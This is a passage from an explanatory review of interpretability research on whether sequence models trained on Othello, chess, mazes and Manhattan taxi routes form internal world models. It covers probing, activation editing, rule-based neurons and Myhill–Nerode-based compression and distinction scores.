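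The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors closest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares, and most of the others belong to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. To check whether the probe's design could have produced this, Lee and colleagues made an artificial encoding. They assigned a random vector to every combination of square and label, and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. A probe of the same design was 99 per cent accurate on this encoding too. But the number of rows and columns between two squares explained only 24 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 54 per cent for Othello-GPT.

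Probe accuracy is weak evidence of a representation's form, because a probe reads the artificial encoding just as well even though that encoding has no geometry of its own. Some of the apparent geometry also comes from the boards, since neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude only that the linear directions can be factored into squares and labels, not that the network itself works with separate squares and labels.

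The network may also contain several copies of the board, and a probe might find one that the network doesn't use. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests for this at the fifth layer, where a linear probe trained on 50,000 games was 99.4 per cent accurate. The researchers removed the part of the activations along the probe's directions and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three labels at random. This is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer. There could still be a nonlinear copy, which a linear probe would miss, as it did with the black and white labels.

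### Reading changes and broken rules

Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. It rose from about 75 per cent at the earliest layer to 97 per cent at the sixth. The network thus represents which discs a move flipped as well as the resulting board.

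In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules themselves by probing the activations for three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one where it traps nothing, and placing one where only the other player legally could. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from one another. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83 (−1 is exactly opposite).

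This result is less surprising than the one about the board because Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves in games where every move is legal. A good network therefore has to come close to computing legality, so a representation of legality is hardly "emergent" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next and compared these distances before and after each move. When given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the method ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Applying it to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features, raised this to about 75 per cent. The activations therefore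 tend to change differently when a player breaks a rule, but legal and illegal moves still overlap a lot on this measure.

### Other networks and other worlds

Most of these findings come from a single trained network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, each model gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1 per cent of the time. So learning to predict legal moves doesn't depend on the details of Othello-GPT's design.

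Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about representations is weaker. They worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations and show little about how a network's representations fit together, so they compared networks with one another. They ran two networks on the same games, found the linear map that best turned one network's activations into the other's, and measured how similar the mapped activations were to the real ones. For networks trained on random games, the average cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.93 when they fitted the map to matching positions, and 0.73 to 0.97 when they fitted it without matching them. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probing.

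However, they made this comparison with networks trained on only 20,000 games, whose top predictions on random games were still illegal 27 to 38 per cent of the time. The networks therefore probably didn't share an accurate representation of the board. They may have shared something much simpler, such as the number of moves played or which squares were already taken. The comparison also doesn't use the actual board, so it can show that two networks are alike without showing that either is right.

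In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used linear probes to read both the board and the players' skill from a model trained on chess games. Skill is not part of the state that the rules define, but it helps predict the next move because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position. Representing the players can therefore help a model trained on human games, but not one trained on random games.

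*Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy et al., 2024) found that linear probes could recover the layout of a maze from a transformer trained to solve mazes. The model's input already lists which cells connect, so the result shows that the network gathered this information into one place, but not that it inferred a hidden state, as a network must do to keep track of flipped discs in Othello.

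### What the probe does itself

Just as a complicated readout could count the walker's steps, a powerful probe could compute the Othello board by itself. The untrained copy of Othello-GPT can be used to check for this, because its random layers still preserve some information about the moves. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was only about 75 per cent accurate on the untrained copy, so it could not compute the board from whatever information remained.

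The check is useful, but it does not rule out that a trained network does most of the computation and leaves an easy last step to the probe. This probably happened with the black and white labels, where the nonlinear probe could work out a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it was. Li and colleagues were right that the activations contained the information, but their probe gave a misleading idea of its form.

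Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more direct way to measure what a probe can learn by itself. In studies of language, they gave every word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A high score on real labels is therefore good evidence about the network only if the probe scores much lower on this control task.

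Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a control for worlds that change step by step. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, they trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, then trained probes to predict the robot's situation partway through a program from the transformer's activations. To see how much the probes contributed, they changed the meanings of the commands, so that a command to turn might instead mean to move, and trained new probes to predict the robot's situation under the new meanings from the same activations. A probe that interprets programs by itself should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The probes did worse with the altered meanings, which suggests that the transformer at least partly represented the original ones.

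### What the moves give away

Even a very simple probe can mislead if the property is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a decoder can reach from a deliberately limited description of the input, without using the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe closes is

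U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 1 means the probe recovers everything the full input could reveal, and a score of 0 or less means it does no better than the limited description. For the walker on the line, the floor equals the ceiling, because counting the R's and L's already gives the position.

The floor, meaning the accuracy possible without the model's activations, can be surprisingly high. Published probes read the age of a chatbot's users from the model's activations with 98 per cent accuracy, but Garg matched that using only the wording of the conversations. The model may still represent the user's age, but the probe's score is no evidence that it does.

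For Othello the ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed floors from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The move number and the square's position alone give 62 per cent accuracy. Adding whether anyone played on the square in the last four moves, and how far it is from the latest move, gives 66 per cent. The most detailed summary also includes who has played on the square, if anyone, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and it gives 80 per cent for black, white and empty, and 81 per cent for mine, theirs and empty.

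Ignoring the central rule of the game still gives the right answer for about four squares in five. About 46 per cent of the squares are empty, and the summary identifies nearly all of them. On the rest, the decoder is right about 64 per cent of the time, because many discs have never flipped or have flipped back. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81.

Garg then trained new probes on the released Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games, and tested them on separate games. With "black" and "white" labels, the linear probe was 74 per cent accurate, below the floor (U = −0.30). The nonlinear probe was 89 per cent accurate, closing 45 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, the linear probe was 99 per cent accurate and closed 92 per cent of the gap.

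The result for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the activations contain. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and it scored well below the 98.3 per cent they reported. Against the same floor, their probe would close about 91 per cent of the gap, although they sampled positions slightly differently. The 45 per cent therefore doesn't show that the network had worked out only half of the flips.

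Garg also gave a linear probe both the activations and the most detailed summary of the moves. Adding the activations to the summary raised accuracy from 80.8 to 98.9 per cent for the labels "mine" and "theirs", but did not raise it for "black" and "white". This is the study's clearest evidence that the activations contain the results of the flips, and that a linear probe can read those results only as "mine" and "theirs".

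So the main claim about Othello-GPT holds up, but the early linear scores are not evidence for it. The 92 per cent figure still depends on the choice of floor. Garg's summaries leave out flips, but a decoder could use rough rules about them, for example that a disc is more likely to have flipped if the opponent has since played nearby. Such rules would raise the floor and leave less of the probe's accuracy for the network to explain. They would have to be very good to account for a probe that is right 99 per cent of the time, but nobody knows how high a floor they would set.

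Averaging accuracy over squares can also make a representation look more complete than it is. If errors were independent, a probe that is 99.6 per cent accurate per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77 per cent of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult boards, so the real share is likely to be higher, but one wrong disc can change which moves are legal. The probe score also does not show whether the network's later layers use the board information. Researchers test this by editing the activations along the probe's directions.

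## Does the model use the state it encodes, and how does it compute it?

A probe may read information that the rest of the network does not use, so researchers edit the board information while the network is running and check whether its predictions change to match the edited board. Such edits work almost every time on Othello-GPT, but the evidence from chess is more mixed. The network seems to work out the board using many small rules about particular squares.

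### Changing one disc

After the opening move C5, the disc on D5 is black and White can answer at C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that a probe reads D5 as white, but leaves the list of moves unchanged. On the edited board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not C6. If the later layers use the network's record of the board, the predictions should change to these five squares; otherwise, the network should keep predicting C6. No game of Othello reaches the edited board, so the network cannot have learned the right answer from an example.

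Li and colleagues made edits of this kind with their nonlinear probe, keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the activations x:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, B′ is the edited board, L measures the mismatch between them, and α sets the step size. The derivative points in the direction that increases the mismatch fastest, so repeated steps in the opposite direction bring the probe's reading to B′.

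Editing one layer is not enough, because later layers still take in information about the old board and partly undo the change. Li and colleagues therefore edited the vector at the latest move, let the network compute the next layer, and repeated this through the last layer. They got the best results when they started at the fourth layer.

They tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the predictions before the edit. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6 per cent of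 the reachable boards had any errors.

Nanda and colleagues got the same result with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square, w, to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + α · w

Adding a fixed direction gives better evidence about the form of the representation than a gradient search does. A gradient search can find any change that produces the desired probe output, including one that has little to do with how the network normally represents a disc. The fixed direction is set in advance, so the success of adding it suggests that the later layers use much the same direction as the probe.

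| Study | Edit | Errors with edit | Errors without edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | gradient, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues | gradient, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues | add a direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues | add a direction, after move 30 | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Nanda and colleagues | subtract the "flipped" direction | 0.49 | 1.69 |

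The last row covers discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs often made the network predict moves as if the disc had not changed colour, though the effect was weaker than that of editing the disc's owner directly.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned something about good moves.

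These edits show that the later layers respond to the board record, but the network may also find legal moves in other ways. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's final step would already give the right set of moves. From about move 30 onwards, the right moves were sometimes available at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often as the game went on. This was also true when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a few simple cues may be enough to find the moves. But edits still worked in the second half of the game (fourth row of the table). In the terms that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, the board record is causal but may not be causally complete.

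### Deleting a chess piece and opening a wall

Karvonen (2024) tried a similar edit on two chess models he had trained on 16 million human games to predict the next character of the game record. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, without changing the game record. He sampled five moves from the model in each position and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer model, 92.0 per cent were legal, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

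Some of this gain could have arisen if the edit merely discouraged the model from moving the deleted piece, since most of its other moves would be legal anyway. Stronger evidence comes from moves that are legal only if the piece is gone, such as a queen's move to the square where a deleted pawn stood. Only 85.4 per cent of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent of all its moves were of this kind. The model therefore treated some of the deleted pieces' squares as empty, but the edits had side effects. In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

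Karvonen could also edit the model's estimate of the players' skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction raised the 16-layer model's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. He suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict the play of weak players. If so, some of a model's bad moves reflect its estimate of the players' skill rather than a poor representation of the position.

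Ivanitskiy and colleagues could read a maze's layout from a transformer's internal state, but could not change its path by editing that layout. Spies, Edwards and colleagues offer an explanation in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). Their networks receive the pairs of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the goal. The networks must then write out the shortest path. In the first layer, attention copies information about each pair into the vector at its semicolon. A sparse autoencoder showed that one network recorded each connection as a single feature. Another, which learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, used two features, one for the particular connection and one shared by all connections. A probe's direction would mix the two, so editing along it would also disturb the shared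 feature.

Editing the autoencoder's features worked better. Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, and checked whether the network changed its path in response. Even in the network with two features per connection, this succeeded in 35 per cent of cases. Switching connections off was less effective, and always failed in that network. However, the mazes used to test removal had more connections than the network could handle as input, so these failures are weak evidence about how it represents a missing connection. The same network could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added to its activations, although it failed when given longer lists of connections as input.

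### Illegal moves with the right board

Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, report that the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next token in most of the chess models they attacked.

Part of their evidence comes from the board-state oracle, an adversary that picks moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model chose its moves from the decoded board, corrupting that board should lead to illegal moves. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this adversary forced an illegal move in 54.1 per cent of games, less often than the random player, which did so in 67.3 per cent. Errors in the decoded board can explain few of these illegal moves, because most were also illegal on that board. Only 14.4 per cent would have been legal there, and 19.3 per cent for the Lichess next-token model.

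Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients, one showing how a change in the activations would affect the probe's error and the other how it would affect the error in predicting the next token. The gradients were almost perpendicular in all 24 models, with cosine similarities between 0 and about 0.03. They infer that probing and next-token prediction rely on independent parts of the representation.

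This is weak evidence against a causal role, because all the probes read the last layer. A network that uses the board in its middle layers will have turned it into scores for moves by then, and any remaining trace of the board may no longer matter. Karvonen's most accurate probes read earlier layers, layer 12 of 16 and layer 6 of 8. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so the gradients show only that the two tasks are about as unrelated in the last layer as chance would make them. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board in their models' activations, and doing so in the middle layers would be a more direct test.

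The illegal moves show that a model can contain enough information to identify a move as illegal and still output it. A successful edit doesn't rule this out, since Karvonen's edited model also made illegal moves. Both results are compatible with a model that uses its encoded board most of the time but combines it with patterns from its training games.

### Future moves in Leela

To use the rules of chess fully, a network would have to represent how moves change the board as well as the board's current state. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for evidence of this in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that receives the current board and gives a probability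 for each legal move. It has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to locate information about a move.

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network takes the checkmate into account when it chooses the knight move, disturbing its information about h4 should make the knight move less likely.

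Jenner and colleagues disturbed that information with activation patching. They made a copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the vector for one square at one layer with the vector from the altered position. To avoid changes that affect only simple patterns, they chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of the network.

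They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of 61 other squares, which excluded the changed square and the target of the first move, averaged only 0.55. In later layers, the target of the first move became the most important square.

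One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the number that controls this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Other heads follow the way pieces move. By inspecting them, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. They suggest that these heads help compute what a piece could do from the square it will reach.

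This is good evidence that future moves affect the present choice, at least in some positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. It is less clear that the network computes each intermediate position. It may have learned to recognise a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate as a single pattern. The square h4 would then matter because it belongs to the pattern, even if the network never represented the board after Black's capture. Choosing changes that the weaker network missed rules out the simplest patterns as an explanation, but not more complicated ones.

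Look-ahead may also fail to determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally but something else overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

### Computing the board without replaying the game

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to find the current board by replaying a whole game and flipping the trapped discs after each move. When it processes move 30, each layer can read only what the layers below it have computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 29 is complete only at the sixth layer, the computation for move 30 cannot use it before the seventh. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a full game this way would take about 60 layers.

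The network can compute whether a square is empty without replaying the game, because that depends only on whether the square's token has occurred. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first layer's attention step and 98.9 per cent after it. They also found that some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. This is consistent with the network recording discs as "mine" and "theirs".

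Working out who owns each disc is harder. In 2024, researchers studying Othello-GPT's internals proposed that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always right. They called this a best guess and did not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron in the second layer that follows one such rule. If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

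These four squares form the top half of a column, and D4 is a centre square, so it always holds a disc. O stands for a disc of the opponent, who has just played A4, and P for a disc of the player who moves next. Before the move, B4, C4 and D4 could hold any of eight combinations. If they held P, P, O, the new disc on A4 flipped the first two, so all three squares now belong to the opponent and the rule is correct. If they held O, P, P, nothing in the column flipped. The move must have flipped discs along another line to be legal, and the rule is wrong about C4 and D4, which still hold P.

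Of the eight combinations, the rule is right about B4 in at least seven, about C4 in at least five and about D4 in at least four. These counts are minimums because the result for P, P, P depends on the discs further down the column. They are not success rates, since some combinations are more common than others, but they show why the rule is useful as a first guess and why other rules must correct it. Gradual correction would also explain why probes read the board more accurately from one layer to the next.

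The many local rules don't show that the network has failed to learn how Othello works, since they might be close to the best its design allows. It has to assess all 64 squares at once, without access to the finished board from the previous turn, so it has to guess from incomplete information. Even a network that applied one general rule would need a copy of it for each square and direction. These copies could look like unrelated checks to someone inspecting the network, just as a short program can become a long series of simple operations when a computer runs it. This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that eight layers allow nothing better. It also explains the number of rules more easily than their mistakes, since an exact copy of the flipping rule would not mark D4 as "theirs" after O, P, P.

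### Neurons that detect legal moves

Unlike computing the board, finding legal moves from it requires no replay of the game. The network only has to check whether a disc on an empty square would trap opposing discs along at least one line. The 60 playable squares have exactly 960 such lines, or 16 per square on average, if each direction and length is counted separately. A network with a reliable detector for each line would never make a mistake at this stage, even though every detector would be local, so using local rules does not by itself make a network unreliable.

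*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a search for such detectors. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation. Each tree uses up to four successive yes-or-no tests of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the rules are like "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine".

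The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average values, sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore captured most of what these neurons contribute.

In a narrower test, the researchers checked whether the neurons follow the specific rules attributed to them. For each playable square, they chose two three-square lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column. They silenced the neurons whose trees matched one line, then compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when the matching line made it legal and 0.031 when only the other line did. The difference was clearer on the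 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 block, where the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of positions with the matching line and 7.9 per cent of the others.

The neurons are thus partly specific to their lines, but silencing them usually left the move well ahead of the illegal ones, and the network still ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones in 99.4 per cent of positions. The researchers think this suggests that they missed some of the mechanisms. Trees with four questions cannot fully describe a detector for a long line, so the search may have missed some rule-like neurons. The search also treats each neuron separately, so it cannot find a rule that several neurons or attention heads carry out together.

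### After an illegal move

Another way to look for the rules in a model is to give it games that break one. Cao and colleagues did this to test their detector for illegal moves, which relies on how far the model's activations shift each turn. Over the four turns starting with an illegal move, these shifts tended to be smaller than in legal games. The detector worked best for moves that trap nothing. Given one such move and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for moves onto occupied squares.

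A shorter step after a move that traps nothing is unsurprising, even if the network doesn't represent the rule that a move must trap something. Such a move should flip nothing, so the board record has less to change. But the measurement covers several turns, so this may be only part of the explanation. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work, which could test them by pushing the activations towards one type of violation and checking what the network predicts. The rules of Othello don't define the board after an illegal move, so there is no correct state to compare with the network's.

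The same study found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but grows during the game, reaching about 7 per cent at move 58. The network's top prediction is almost always legal, so most of these errors would not appear in the usual test. The errors may be related to the network's record of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that this record is less accurate near the end of the game, but could not tell whether the board is harder for the network to compute at that stage or less useful to it.

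### Local rules and the rules of the game

A network with a complete set of accurate local rules would make the same moves as a network with one general rule, so no test of their output could distinguish them. Their moves would differ only if some of the local rules were missing or unreliable, and then mainly in positions that depend on those rules.

Most of the successes so far are consistent with both explanations. For example, Othello-GPT is accurate on games with an opening left out of its training data, but local detectors could account for this because the same short lines of discs occur after other openings. Even the edits to unreachable boards do not distinguish between the two explanations. Although the whole board never occurred in training, each line on it may have, so 960 local detectors could handle the new combination.

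A better test would withhold a line from training instead of an opening. Researchers could remove every game in which, say, one particular diagonal makes H3 legal, but keep games in which other lines make H3 legal and similar diagonals make other squares legal. They could then test the network on positions where only the missing diagonal makes H3 legal. A network that had learned a general rule for trapping discs should include H3 among the legal moves, while one with separate detectors for different lines should often leave it out, because it had no examples from which to learn that diagonal.

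We can also ask whether the network's rules for different squares share a common form. Lee and colleagues found some shared structure in how Othello-GPT records the contents of squares, but a search that describes one neuron at a time does not test whether the rules share structure too. If the detector for a diagonal on one side of the board were a shifted copy of the detector on the other side, the large number of rules would be less significant. If each detector had its own exceptions, the network's errors should cluster on particular lines, most likely those that were rare in training.

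## Does a model treat different routes to the same state alike?

If a model tracks the state, it should make the same predictions after any two sequences that lead to the same state. On the walker's line, "R, stay" and "stay, R" both end at position 2, so the same moves are possible after either. In a city laid out as a grid, a taxi reaches the same corner whether it drives one block north and then one block east, or east first and then north. A model that allows different turns after these two routes is not treating the corner as one place. Vafa and colleagues (2024) developed a score for this test and another for the converse, that sequences leading to different states should have different continuations. Both scores use only the model's output.

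### The continuations that separate two states

The scores are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. According to the theorem, a set of legal sequences comes from a finite automaton exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent sequences. The smallest such automaton, called the minimal automaton, has one state for each group. So for any two different states of the minimal automaton, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

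For example, all finished games of Othello lead to the same state of the minimal automaton, whatever the final board looks like, because no move can follow any of them. The five positions on the walker's line are five different states. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next tokens, so a test that checks only the next token cannot distinguish them, but "L, L" is legal from 3 and illegal from 2.

Let L_W(q) be the set of non-empty continuations that the rules of the world W allow from state q. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states contains the continuations that are legal from both:

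MNI_W(q₁, q₂) = L_W(q₁) ∩ L_W(q₂).

The Myhill–Nerode boundary contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and that first separate the two states at their last token:

MNB_W(q₁, q₂) = all a₁…aₖ in L_W(q₁) but not in L_W(q₂), where a₁…aⱼ is in MNI_W(q₁, q₂) for every j < k.

For positions 3 and 2, the interior includes "L", "R, R" and "stay, L". The boundary has one member with at most two tokens, "L, L", and two with three tokens, "stay, L, L" and "L, stay, L". The continuation "L, L, stay" is also legal only from 3, but it isn't in the boundary because its first two tokens already separate the positions. Reversing the order of the positions changes the boundary, whose shortest member is then "R, R, R", which is legal from 2 but not from 3.

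The interior can be enormous. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a sequence of four moves distinguishes two boards in cumulative Connect-4, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not.

### Scoring an imagined model

A model has a boundary of its own. Let L_m(s) be the set of continuations that the model m accepts after the sequence s. The model's boundary for two sequences, MNB_m(s₁, s₂), is defined in the same way as the true one, with L_m(s₁) and L_m(s₂) in place of the legal continuations. If s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂, two fractions compare the boundaries:

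recall = |MNB_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |MNB_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |MNB_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |MNB_m(s₁, s₂)|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, and A \ B means the members of A that are not in B. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

When q₁ and q₂ are different states, these fractions are called distinction recall and distinction precision. When they are the same state, there is no true boundary, so recall is undefined and any difference the model draws between them is an error. Precision is then called compression precision, or compression. It is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

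A hypothetical model of the walker remembers only the last two tokens. It excludes L after "L, L", excludes R after "R, R", and allows everything else. The table scores this model on continuations of at most two tokens.

| First sequence | Second sequence | True positions | Allowed only after the first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, stay | R, R, L | 3 and 2 | L, L | recall 1, precision 1 |
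| R, R, stay | R, stay, stay | 3 and 2 | nothing | recall 0 |
| R, stay, stay | R, R, L | 2 and 2 | L, L | compression 0 |
| R, R, L | R, stay, stay | 2 and 2 | nothing | compression 1 |

The model gets a perfect score in the first row by luck. It rejects "L, L" after "R, R, L" because that would make three L's in a row, which happens to be correct at position 2. With continuations of up to three tokens, recall in this row falls to 1/3, because the model allows "stay, L, L" and "L, stay, L" after both sequences. The last two rows compare the same two sequences in opposite orders, and the error shows up in only one of them.

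Neither kind of score is enough without the other. A model that allows every token after any input scores 1 on compression because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

### Measuring the boundary of a real network

Boundaries are usually too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimate the scores from samples. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

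The compression test for taxi routes starts with a random state, meaning a current intersection and a destination. Two random walks backwards from the intersection, both of the same chosen length, produce two histories that lead to that state. The test then samples 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model would also accept every token after the other. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0. More samples could reveal more failures, so the reported score is an upper bound.

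For distinction, they sample 1,000 pairs of different states and a history leading to each state. To estimate recall, they list the continuations in the true boundary that are up to five tokens long and check whether the model accepts each one after the first history but not the second. To estimate precision, they sample 30 continuations from the model, find where it first treats the two histories differently, and check whether the two histories also differ there under the rules.

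### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started with records of where New York taxi rides began and ended in early 2014. They kept about 3.4 million rides within Manhattan and matched each ride's start and end to a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each connecting two neighbouring intersections. A training sequence contains the origin, the destination, a list of directions such as N or SW, and an end token. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way, and the end token is legal only at the destination.

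They built three training sets:

- For shortest paths, they computed the shortest route between the two ends of each ride.
- For noisy shortest paths, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and computed the shortest routes again. They did this with 50 different sets of delays.
- For random walks, they chose a random intersection and a length from 3 to 100, then chose every turn at random. The destination is simply wherever the walk ended.

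They trained two transformers on each set, one with 12 layers and 89.3 million parameters and the other with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each set, they analysed the one that predicted held-out routes better.

| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Passes through the data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | until it overfitted | 89.3 million |
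| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 5 | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1 | 1.5 billion |

The models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for origins and destinations that had not been paired in training. Of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths, 97 per cent were the shortest.

The next table compares the older tests with the new scores. The probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the last layer. It was right 10 per cent of the time on an untrained transformer.

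| Training set | Top prediction legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100 per cent are rounded; no model was perfect. On the older tests, all three models seem to represent the taxi's location and which turns are legal there. But the two trained on shortest paths fail nearly every compression test and miss most of the differences between states. The random-walk model distinguishes states almost perfectly, yet for half the states it accepts a continuation after one route to the state but rejects it after another.

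The shortest-path models have low distinction recall partly because of what they learned to predict. A turn away from the destination is legal but almost never part of a shortest path, so even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give it a probability near zero. Such a predictor would therefore reject many members of the true boundary after both histories. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest way onward is the same whichever route led to the intersection. However, the histories in the test are random routes, which resemble the random-walk training data much more than they resemble shortest paths, so the test may favour the random-walk model.

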